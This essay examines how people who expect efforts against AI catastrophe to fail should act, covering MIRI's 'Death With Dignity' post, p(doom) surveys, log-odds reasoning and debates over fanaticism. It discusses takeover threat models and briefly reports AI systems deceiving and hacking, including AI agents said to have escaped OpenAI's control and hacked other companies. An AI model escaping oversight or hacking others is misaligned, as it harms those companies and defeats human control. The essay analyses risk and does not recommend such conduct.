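# How to act well when efforts to reduce AI risk will probably fail

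## Why some people expect efforts against AI risk to fail

An existential catastrophe from AI is one in which advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many researchers and campaigners work to prevent one, but some of them think they will probably fail. Since 2022, they and their critics have argued about how someone who expects failure should act. The best-known pessimists work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The most prominent is its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

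### The case for catastrophe by default

*The Problem*, written for MIRI by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), first claims that AI progress will not stop at human ability. It says that once engineers have automated a task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than people. In about a year, AI went from never having beaten a professional at the board game Go to never losing to one. If this pattern held across all abilities, it would produce superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans at everything, including science and war. The paper then argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

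The argument depends mostly on the step about wrong goals. Developers train a modern AI system, a huge network of numbers, until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing goals into it, which is why MIRI's staff describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". Yudkowsky holds that training a system to appear friendly does not make it want what people want, and that the difference would show once its abilities had grown far beyond those it had in training. Researchers call the task of giving AI the intended goals "alignment". According to MIRI, nobody understands the inner workings of present systems well enough to steer them reliably, let alone much stronger ones. Some people inside the industry agree that the problem is unsolved. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the alignment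 lead at the AI company Anthropic admitted to having no clear solution.

Competition makes it hard for AI developers to wait while a problem remains unsolved. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories saw a real risk that AI's abilities would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, though they did not predict a catastrophe. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing progress. Two months later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his complaint that the two rival companies cared more about beating each other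 than about acting responsibly.

### How far the estimates differ

People in the field call their estimate of the probability of catastrophe p(doom). The term spread in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). A day after the post, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported a rise in public questions about p(doom). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, estimated the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

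Others give much higher estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has said that he would give governments a figure of 10% over 20 years, but in April 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was above 50% (both quoted by Bensinger and colleagues). Yudkowsky's estimate is near the top of the range. *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a New York Times article, reports that when Yudkowsky first met its reporter, he said there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter.

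Surveys cover more people, though each has its own bias. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered questions ahead of a summit. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. People who think the risk is negligible rarely attend such a summit, so these estimates are probably higher than those of experts in general. The research group AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group in 2023, inviting about 20,000 AI researchers and receiving 2,778 responses. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, declined to answer after reading the questions because he thought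 many of them assumed the pessimists' perspective. If sceptics were more likely than others not to respond, the true median is lower.

Two further surveys asked about attitudes rather than probabilities. In one, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risks as their greatest worry about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of respondents to the other survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable systems. These results are compatible, because a researcher may think a catastrophe 5% likely, worry more about harms that are already happening, and still want the industry to slow down.

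The figures are also hard to compare because they concern different events over different periods. Hubinger and Nanda were talking about extinction, whereas the summit survey and AI Impacts also included permanent disempowerment. The distinction can matter a lot. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would lead to literal extinction only about a quarter of the time. Even so, most of these estimates make survival more likely than not. A 10% risk leaves a 90% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, and the summit's median leaves a 75% chance. Someone who expects humanity to fail therefore disagrees with most of the worried experts as well as the unworried ones.

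Some critics object to putting any number on p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) mocks it as a number people make up to avoid thinking through a tangled question. Shendruk objects that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific when no data support it. They have a point, but it also applies to confident optimism. Nobody has a record of past superintelligences, so a p(doom) of one in a million rests on judgement, just as one of 99.5% does.

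Other critics dispute the pessimists' arguments. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer people who had told them that their work on AI would destroy the world. They object that no evidence could count against the pessimists' account. Clara Collier, in a review for *Asterisk* magazine, noted that in 2008 Yudkowsky was describing hand-coded AI and doubted that neural networks had much potential. She complained that his conclusions did not change when neural networks took over the field. She added that today's systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and habits of thought, so the way they are developed might count in favour of safety.

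Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied that Yudkowsky's guesses about which technology would succeed had never mattered to the conclusion. He argued that any system able to end wars or greatly extend human life would be extremely powerful, and that building one that doesn't care about human flourishing is many orders of magnitude easier than building one that does. Sabien thinks neural networks make this worse because their builders don't understand them, and he counts the deception and hacking already seen in AI systems as confirmation. Another participant answered that these arguments show that powerful AI is hard to make safe, which is a much weaker claim than that it will kill everyone. An AI might strike a deal with humanity, or have no aims of its own and work as a tool. This is the main gap in the case for near-certain doom, because a person can accept that nobody knows how to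 align a superintelligence and still arrive at Hubinger's figure rather than Yudkowsky's.

### The post of 1 April 2022

MIRI began with nearly the opposite outlook. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI's January 2024 account, he decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. It later spent several years building communities of people concerned with existential risk, then worked on the theory of how intelligent agents reason, and in 2017 began a more engineering-heavy research programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that this programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main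 effort.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. He imagined a partial success in which researchers who study the insides of AI systems find signs that a new model may be planning to deceive its operators. Management asks what to do, and nobody knows. The company carries on because rival projects are close behind and the evidence is uncertain.

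Yudkowsky argued that when the chance of survival is this low, doubling it still leaves it at 0% after rounding, and people find it hard to stay motivated. He proposed that they aim instead to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity", and he measured dignity by how much an action adds to humanity's log odds of survival.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, here in base 2. One unit of log odds is a bit, and gaining one bit doubles the odds. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.5%. The odds of survival are then 1 to 199, and the log odds are about −7.6. A project that added one bit would raise the odds to 2 to 199, a chance of just under 1%. At even odds, where the log odds are 0, the same bit would raise the chance of survival from 50% to about 67%.

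When an imagined questioner in the post asked whether dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, Yudkowsky answered that giving up would not improve the log odds of survival. He expected to be wrong about some part of the situation, and thought there was a slight chance that the error would turn out in humanity's favour. People who had kept working and kept an accurate view of their position would be best placed to take advantage of it. He argued on similar grounds against lying or breaking moral rules for the sake of plans that would fail anyway.

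The post drew more than 500 comments. A commenter called AI_WAIFU rejected it in strong language, saying that aiming for a dignified death was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds. Another asked why so many people had voted for something that would make nobody happier or more productive. A third wrote that the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment.

The post's April Fool's date added to the confusion. Near the end, the questioner asks whether the post is a joke, and Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!" before telling the reader to work out what is true. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, later posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. It said that, as far as he knew, only the title and that last answer were jokes, and the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. He also wrote that MIRI had not given up and did not require its researchers to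 think in terms of dignity. Much of MIRI's research leadership considered success very unlikely, but this was not new. A newspaper had reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI.

Bensinger also said that not everyone on the research team was so gloomy. In his own survey a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers are too few to judge the whole institute by, but three of these people gave humanity roughly a one in three chance.

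### From research to politics

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky had doubted that persuasion would be enough. He wrote that if the leading companies held back, another would destroy the world perhaps a year later. MIRI nevertheless moved towards persuasion, now aimed at governments. It announced in its January 2024 update that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, but they had also seen the public and officials take the danger more seriously in 2023 than they had expected. At one US Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their p(doom).

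MIRI's new objective, according to its communications plan, was to convince major powers "to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". Malo Bourgon, the institute's new chief executive, wrote that such efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of looked worse. One colleague disagreed in a footnote to the update. She thought that MIRI's comparative advantage lay in research, and expected more from influencing AI companies than from substantial regulation within the next one to three years.

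Yudkowsky and Soares claimed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. The book divided reviewers. That December, MIRI (2025) wrote in a fundraising appeal that "the situation is not hopeless", because no superintelligence exists yet and people can still prevent one from being built. Its staff had by then drafted an international agreement to prohibit developing superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses the agreement for general readers.

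MIRI now says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", that alignment research is not on course to succeed in time, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until that research succeeds. Its staff have sounded somewhat more hopeful about public attention. In a September 2026 anniversary post named after the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and recounted how AI agents had escaped OpenAI's control that summer and hacked other companies. By early November MIRI was telling its readers that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing Coxon's resignation, calls from within the industry for a possible slowdown, and the incidents with rogue AI.

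The pessimism of 2022 was mainly about whether researchers could solve a technical problem. By late 2026 MIRI's hopes depended on governments stopping the AI race, which its leaders had also called unlikely. Someone who shares this outlook still has to decide what to aim for when any project will most likely fail, and what to believe while planning, since a plan often looks worth making only if one assumes things are better than they seem. They also have to work out how to keep going for years and how hard to work. Finally, they have to decide whether the prospect of losing everything could ever justify deception, sabotage or violence, a question that became more pressing in 2026 after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

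## How to value a small improvement in very poor odds

Yudkowsky's proposal to count dignity in log odds rests on an assumption about how effort turns into success. He assumes that a given amount of useful work multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor, whether those odds are terrible or good. If b is the log odds in bits, the chance of survival is

p = 1/(1 + 2^(−b)).

The graph of p against b is the S-shaped logistic curve. It is almost flat where success is nearly impossible, climbs steeply around even odds, and flattens again where success is nearly certain.

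### What one bit buys

| Chance of survival | Log odds in bits | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.63 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 3.17 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 6.63 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

At 90%, one bit adds fewer than five percentage points, although it almost halves the remaining risk.

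For improvements much smaller than a bit, the slope of the curve gives the gain. The odds, o, equal 2^b, and p = o/(1 + o). The odds grow by o × ln 2 per bit, and p grows by 1/(1 + o)² per unit of odds. Multiplying these two rates gives

dp/db = ln 2 × o/(1 + o)² = p(1 − p) × ln 2,

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The slope is greatest at p = 50%, where it is about 17 percentage points per bit. At 1% it is about 0.7 points, and at 0.1% about 0.07.

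Yudkowsky concluded that people should work hardest when extra effort would improve the odds most. He wrote in 2022 that he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

MIRI's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* puts the curve to a harsher use. Amber, an investor, asks Coral, a computer-security expert, to advise a careless company that is building drones to trade in poor countries. Amber says that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral replies that tactful advice might multiply the odds by five, from a million to one against to 200,000 to one against, which still rounds to 0.0%. For a company that started at 15%, the same factor of five would raise the chance to about 47%. Coral recommends giving up on what nobody can save, and suggests that Amber might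 back a better-run rival. People who fear an AI catastrophe have only one planet to protect, but they could move to another cause, so the flat part of the curve raises the question of whether they should.

The same amount of work may not add the same number of bits at all starting odds, but one participant in the forum discussions offered a model in which it does. Suppose alignment research succeeds only if its quality passes some threshold T. Researchers expect to reach quality m, but the actual result varies around m according to a bell-shaped logistic distribution with spread s. The chance of passing the threshold is then 1/(1 + e^(−(m − T)/s)). Each unit increase in m adds 1/(s × ln 2) bits to the log odds of success, however far m is from T.

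The result depends on the shape of the distribution. If quality followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, raising the mean by a tenth of a unit would add 0.23 bits at even odds and 0.47 bits if the mean were three units below the threshold. The same improvement would then add about twice as many bits when the odds are poor, but it would raise the probability of success by only about 0.05 percentage points, compared with about 4 at even odds.

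The same participant used log odds to separate two disagreements. A very successful project might cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% by the participant's estimate, and from 99% to 98% by Yudkowsky's. Each is a change of roughly one bit in log odds. The two people can therefore agree on how much the project helps while disagreeing about how doomed humanity is anyway.

### Maximising log odds or the chance of survival

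Log odds rise whenever the chance of survival rises, so a person with a single estimate of that chance will rank plans in the same order by either measure. The rankings can differ when the person is unsure which estimate is right and averages the log odds across the possibilities. Suppose the true chance is either 0.1% or 50%. Gaining one bit, which doubles the odds, adds about 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. Someone who counts only bits treats these gains as equal, although the second is about 167 times as large.

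The difference can change which project a person should choose. Imagine someone who is 90% confident that the chance of survival is 0.1% and 10% confident that it is 50%. Project A would add one bit, but only if the low figure is right. Project B would add half a bit, but only if the high figure is right. Project A has the larger average gain in log odds, at 0.9 bits compared with 0.05 for B. But A raises the overall chance of survival by only 0.09 percentage points, while B raises it by 0.86. B is better for survival as long as the person's credence in the high figure is above about 1.2%.

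A convinced pessimist who wants humanity to survive therefore has reason to value work that helps only if the pessimism is wrong. A commenter on the 2022 post made this point and added that the reason does not apply to someone who maximises log odds. Having a reason to do such work does not make the easier case more likely to be true.

Another commenter objected that a consistent decision-maker cannot have average log odds as a goal. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, a person gives each final outcome a value and weights it by its probability. If survival and catastrophe are the only outcomes that matter, a plan's expected utility rises in a straight line with the chance of survival. The commenter compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss gives a better overall chance of survival, 0.55%, but its average log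 odds are worse, at −8.3 bits compared with −7.6 for the flat chance.

A person who judged choices by average log odds might refuse even free information. Suppose they put humanity's chances at 0.55%, or −7.5 bits, and a test would reveal whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%. They would expect the test to lower their average log odds by 0.8 bits. But the test itself doesn't change humanity's chances, and the result could help people choose better projects.

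A defender of log odds replied with an analogy from gambling. A gambler who expects to make many more bets should risk only a fraction of the bankroll on each. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling the whole bankroll and a 49% chance of losing it has a positive expected return, but someone who takes it ten times in a row has about one chance in 840 of avoiding ruin. People with very low odds of success are in a similar position if they expect more chances to multiply those odds but no chance to add a large amount of probability at once. The defender advised collecting bits of log odds in the short run while caring about probability in the long run.

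The analogy is a better argument for counting in bits than for making bits the goal. Ten projects worth one bit each would together raise humanity's chances from 0.1% to about 51%. The first would add a tenth of a percentage point and the last almost 17, but the order is arbitrary, and without any one of the ten the total would be only 34%. Counting in bits gives every project equal credit, rather than giving later ones more as percentage points do.

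A critic pointed out that anyone who expected to gain more bits would already have a higher estimate. The value of the first bit therefore depends on how likely the others are. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the other nine projects all succeed, and that otherwise none of them does. The first bit is then worth about 0.27 percentage points instead of 0.1, and almost two thirds of its value comes from the unlikely case in which the others succeed. One participant gave the example of electing a president who would listen to a warning from scientists, which would not solve the problem but could make a later plan more likely to work. The same participant thought dignity was essentially the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, with added warnings that the odds are low and most attractive plans are fake.

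Others treated log odds mainly as an aid to motivation. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes dignity as a deliberate change of goal for people who would otherwise do nothing. Log odds can rise by any amount, while survival is all or nothing. The best policy for the new goal may not be the best for the old one, but according to the (same) piece, this should do less damage than adopting a false belief, which would spread errors to a person's other beliefs. The choice between projects A and B shows that the damage can still be considerable.

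In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted the aim of maximising log odds but disliked the name and proposed another. One commenter on his essay could not see how much the log odds were supposed to help. Another answered that people can detect differences in dignity more easily than differences in the chance of survival. Two plans may both seem to offer a 0% chance of survival, while one seems worth three units of dignity and the other four. The commenter rightly called this the crux, because noticing smaller differences in dignity is useful only if they track the chance of survival.

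Log odds are most useful for recording contributions that multiply together. One reader remarked that a person can measure wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally, and the same is true of measuring progress in bits of log odds. Someone choosing between projects should convert the bits back into probabilities before averaging.

### Whether a tiny chance can justify a large effort

In terms of probability, a project worth a whole bit adds only about one chance in a thousand when the chance of survival is 0.1%. The usual way to decide whether that is worth the effort is to calculate the expected value, by multiplying the probability of each result by its value and adding up the products. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, one chance in a thousand of preventing it is worth about eight million lives in expectation. If 10,000 people contribute equally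 to the project, each accounts for about 800 of those lives.

For comparison, *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) cites an estimate that a charity distributing bed nets against malaria prevented one child's death for about $3,710 in 2019. At that price, preventing 800 deaths would cost about $3 million. On these assumptions, a pessimist who could otherwise have given away $3 million would do about as much good by working on AI risk as by funding bed nets.

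Counting future people makes a small reduction in extinction risk far more valuable. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes a blogger who gives a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people, which works out to 10^48 expected people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would then be worth 10^28 lives. Another writer quoted there argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, so a sceptic would have to show that such a future is vanishingly unlikely. With numbers like these, almost any effort that might slightly reduce the risk looks better than saving people today.

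Bostrom showed where this reasoning can lead in a case called Pascal's mugging. A mugger without a weapon asks a man for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. The man thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But however small a probability he gives it, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people conclude that there is a mistake somewhere in the reasoning.

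Philosophers call the willingness to take such bets fanaticism. Wilkinson defines it as the view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the guarantee. In his main example, a fanatic would spend $2,000 on speculative physics research that has perhaps one chance in 10^100 of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future, rather than on preventing one death from malaria for certain.

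Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but he doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study he cites, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He defends fanaticism with arguments that do not assume people should maximise expected value.

One of them, which he traces to Nicholas Beckstead, uses a series of small steps. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) tells it as a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less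 than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

The exchanges each look sensible but lead to a result that looks mad. One response is to refuse some exchange, which means passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Another is to accept the last ticket, which they call recklessness and is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. The remaining option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options unpalatable and leave the paradox unresolved.

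### The cost of ignoring small probabilities

Timidity also causes trouble at ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It would clearly be better if winning saved 10,000 lives in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 lives in the other. Each repetition of this change multiplies the larger prize by ten and takes one more life from the smaller one. After 1,000 repetitions, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A person who is timid about these numbers has to deny that the final raffle is better than the original, even though every step improved it.

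Timidity can also make a choice depend on events that the choice cannot affect. One way to be timid is to hold that the total value of the world has an upper limit. If wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the total may already be near that limit. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add almost nothing, which is hard to believe.

Wilkinson's Indology objection, named after the study of India's history, builds on a similar problem. Suppose a person rejects fanaticism and judges a particular long shot to be no better than a safe benefit. The person is also very uncertain how much good or bad happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which neither option can change. For some kinds of uncertainty about the past, adding it to both options gives the long shot at least as good a chance of reaching any given total value, and a better chance of reaching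 some totals, so the person has to prefer the long shot. But the person knows that years of archaeology would remove the uncertainty and, whatever they revealed, restore the original judgement.

This argument needs a probability distribution with very heavy tails, in which extreme values stay fairly likely. Wilkinson reports that the philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks people's real uncertainty about the wider universe has roughly this form. If Tarsney is right, even people who reject expected value should accept many long shots with a probability of one in a billion or more. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines the Indology argument alongside Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant places and times. It also states fanaticism for losses, the form that matters for preventing catastrophes, which says that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster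 is even worse.

Recklessness has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person can construct a gamble that is better, by that person's standards, than every one of its possible results. The model is the St Petersburg gamble, which gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, though every prize is finite. Whatever prize the reckless person won, they would exchange it for another try.

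A reckless person will also prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any finite benefit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that could use its resources to build a utopia or to search for a way of creating infinite value, though it is almost sure that no such way exists. A reckless civilisation would probably devote nearly everything to the search, and keep searching as the evidence against success grew.

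Such results have led some philosophers to propose ignoring very small probabilities. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and Bradley Monton has recently defended it. Beckstead and Thomas object that the simple rule depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten more happy years can be described as one likely outcome or as a huge number of slightly different decades, each improbable enough to ignore.

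They offer a repaired version in which a person ignores a gamble's best and worst outcomes, except to break ties, if the chance of doing at least that well or that badly is below a threshold. This avoids the problem of description but leaves a sudden jump at the threshold. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The rule also still favors some long shots. With a threshold of 0.00001, a probability of 0.000011 of a large enough prize beats any guaranteed benefit.

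All of these positions are uncomfortable, but a pessimist about AI may not have to choose between them. The paradoxes depend on probabilities such as one in 10^21. A 0.1% or 1% chance that humanity survives is far larger, and someone can refuse every mugger and still think such a chance is worth a great effort. The blogger's calculation, however, uses one part in 10^20, so it requires accepting something close to fanaticism. A summary of Petra Kosonen's working paper on tiny probabilities and the far future describes a middle position, in which someone could discount small probabilities, and so refuse the mugger, but still care about the distant future.

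### Humanity's chance and one person's share

Humanity's chance of survival and one person's effect on it are separate numbers, and either can be small without the other being small. Suppose again that 10,000 people together add one bit. If the chance of survival starts at 0.1%, each person's equal share of the gain is about one in ten million. If it starts at 50%, the share is about one in 60,000. So even someone who thinks survival is likely can expect to make very little personal difference, as a voter can in a close election. Equal shares are a simplification, since some contributors will be redundant and others essential.

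The effect of a rule about ignoring small probabilities depends on this distinction. If each person applies the threshold of 0.00001 to the difference they make, one in ten million is too small to count, and all 10,000 stop work. Together they give up a gain of one in a thousand, which is 100 times the threshold. If they instead apply it to what happens to the world, the chance of survival is 0.1% whether or not any one of them takes part. That is well above the threshold, so each contribution counts in full. They would disregard survival under this rule only if its probability fell below the threshold.

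People who want to know that they personally made a difference may prefer to apply the rule to their own share. Beckstead and Thomas mention this way of valuing actions and refer to objections by Hilary Greaves and colleagues. The example of the 10,000 gives one reason to doubt it, since each of them would be following a rule that defeats what all of them want. Greaves does take the wider worry about tiny probabilities seriously, however. She and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's decisions, but according to a summary of Wilkinson's paper, they regard objections to fanaticism as among the strongest against it.

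Monton gives a different reason for resisting long shots. People live only once and make too few decisions for extreme gambles to average out, so anyone who cares how their life actually goes should not maximise expected value. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when people choose for themselves. But he replies that in moral choices, the state of the world depends on countless decisions by many people, so if they all maximise expected value, even the long shots will eventually succeed.

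The argument that maximizing expected value works out best in the long run suits a foundation that funds thousands of unrelated projects better than it suits AI risk. The foundation's gains and losses average out, whereas everyone working to prevent an AI catastrophe shares a single result. If 10,000 people raise humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, they will almost certainly fail together, and no later attempt will make up for it. Their work may still have had the highest expected value of anything they could have done, but they have to defend it on that ground, without appealing to the long run.

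They also need evidence that their work helps at all. Nobody can directly measure a probability of one in ten million. If a project might just as easily speed up dangerous AI, higher stakes don't strengthen the case for it, because they increase the possible harm as much as the benefit. Beckstead and Thomas note that people who face a real long shot naturally wonder whether their evidence is reliable, whether they are reasoning well and whether someone is tricking them. The probabilities are given in the thought experiments, but a person planning work on AI has to estimate them and has a strong motive to find that the plan could succeed.

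## Planning without pretending that the odds are better

Yudkowsky addressed this temptation in his 2022 post, where an imagined questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and has heard arguments that the scheme is almost certainly doomed. The questioner wants to act as if it will work, because if the arguments are right, everyone dies anyway. Yudkowsky called this relying on a comfortable improbability, an unlikely assumption that people adopt because their plan is hopeless without it.

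### When it makes sense to assume success

The questioner's reasoning has a sound core, because a choice matters only where it can change the result. Suppose a scheme depends on an assumption that has probability q. Let g be the amount the scheme adds to the chance of survival if the assumption is true, and h the amount it adds if the assumption is false. On average the scheme adds

q × g + (1 − q) × h.

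If h is zero for every available plan, the choice of plan doesn't matter when the assumption is false. The best plan is then the one with the largest g, however small q is, so a planner may as well reason as if the assumption were true.

Card players who are losing often plan around the draws that could still save them. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game Magic: The Gathering, calls these cards or events "outs", and planning around them "playing to your outs". Suppose a player's only hope is to draw a card that sweeps the creatures off the board. The player loses nothing by assuming the card is coming and holding back a creature to play afterwards, because without the card the game is lost anyway. If the card comes, this player will probably win, while one who carried on normally will probably still lose, having taken too much damage in the meantime. In one professional match,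 Craig Jones aimed a damaging spell at his opponent rather than at the opponent's best creature, since killing the creature would only have delayed his own defeat. He then drew the card that dealt the last three points of damage.

The player in the example knows that no other card would help, and a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. People with a scheme for aligning AI rarely know that nothing else would help. If other work would be useful even when the scheme's assumption is false, h is above zero for that work and q matters again. That is why the pessimist choosing between projects A and B had to multiply each gain by a credence, a step Yudkowsky's questioner leaves out.

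### Surprises that nobody chose

Yudkowsky's main reply was that worlds where humanity survives would not look like the ones the questioner imagines. He thought luck would come as an unforeseen error in humanity's favour, which nobody can pick in advance. Any particular miracle that someone hopes for is much less likely than some miracle happening at all. People who have arranged their thinking around one miracle may not notice a different one, or may have no resources left to act on it.

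Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there are 20 independent strokes of luck that might each save humanity, and each has a 0.5% chance of happening. A group that prepares for only one of them has at most a 0.5% chance of success. A group that prepares for all 20, but has only a one-in-five chance of exploiting any that happens, has about a 2% chance of success. This advantage depends on how well the second group is prepared. If its chance of exploiting each one were only one in 50, its chance of success would be about 0.2%, and the first group would do better.

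Yudkowsky did not expect such luck to be common. He wrote that when engineers are badly wrong about rocketry, the rocket usually explodes even earlier than they feared, rather than landing on target after burning half the expected fuel.

He also thought that desperate schemes usually do harm, because they take people and money from work that would help in the world as it seems to be, and because their inventors tend to dismiss criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. A harmful scheme has a negative h. Suppose a scheme relies on an assumption that has a 1% chance of being true. If the scheme adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival when the assumption is true and subtracts 0.2 points when it is false, it lowers that chance by about 0.1 points on average. A commenter on Ladish's essay, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, thought such schemes would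 be especially harmful if different people committed to different ones.

### How assumptions multiply

Yudkowsky wrote that even if expected value could justify risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once. In practice, people do it repeatedly, and few keep track of how many such assumptions they have made. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false.

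Suppose a plan needs five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 0.2^5, or 0.032%. Even if the plan then guaranteed survival, it would add at most 0.032 percentage points to the chance of survival. A dull project that adds 0.1 points in the world as it probably is would add about three times as much. With only four assumptions, the plan could add up to 0.16 points, more than the dull project. Someone who doesn't count the assumptions won't notice that the fifth makes the plan the worse choice.

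This example depends on the assumptions being independent, and Yudkowsky himself has warned against careless multiplication. In a post on what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, he criticised the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump needed to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each. After Trump passed four, this method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

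Silver's main mistake, on this account, was forgetting that success at early stages is evidence about later ones. People who multiply stages also tend to overlook other routes to the same result. And because they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, they can make almost anything look impossible by dividing it into enough stages.

The five assumptions could be linked in the same way. If alignment is easier than it looks, several of them might be true for that reason. The table compares independent assumptions with linked ones. In the linked case, the first assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and each later one has a 60% chance if all the earlier ones are true.

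| Assumptions needed | Chance that all are true, if independent | Chance that all are true, if linked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 2.6% |

With linked assumptions, the plan could add up to 2.6 percentage points, 26 times as much as the dull project.

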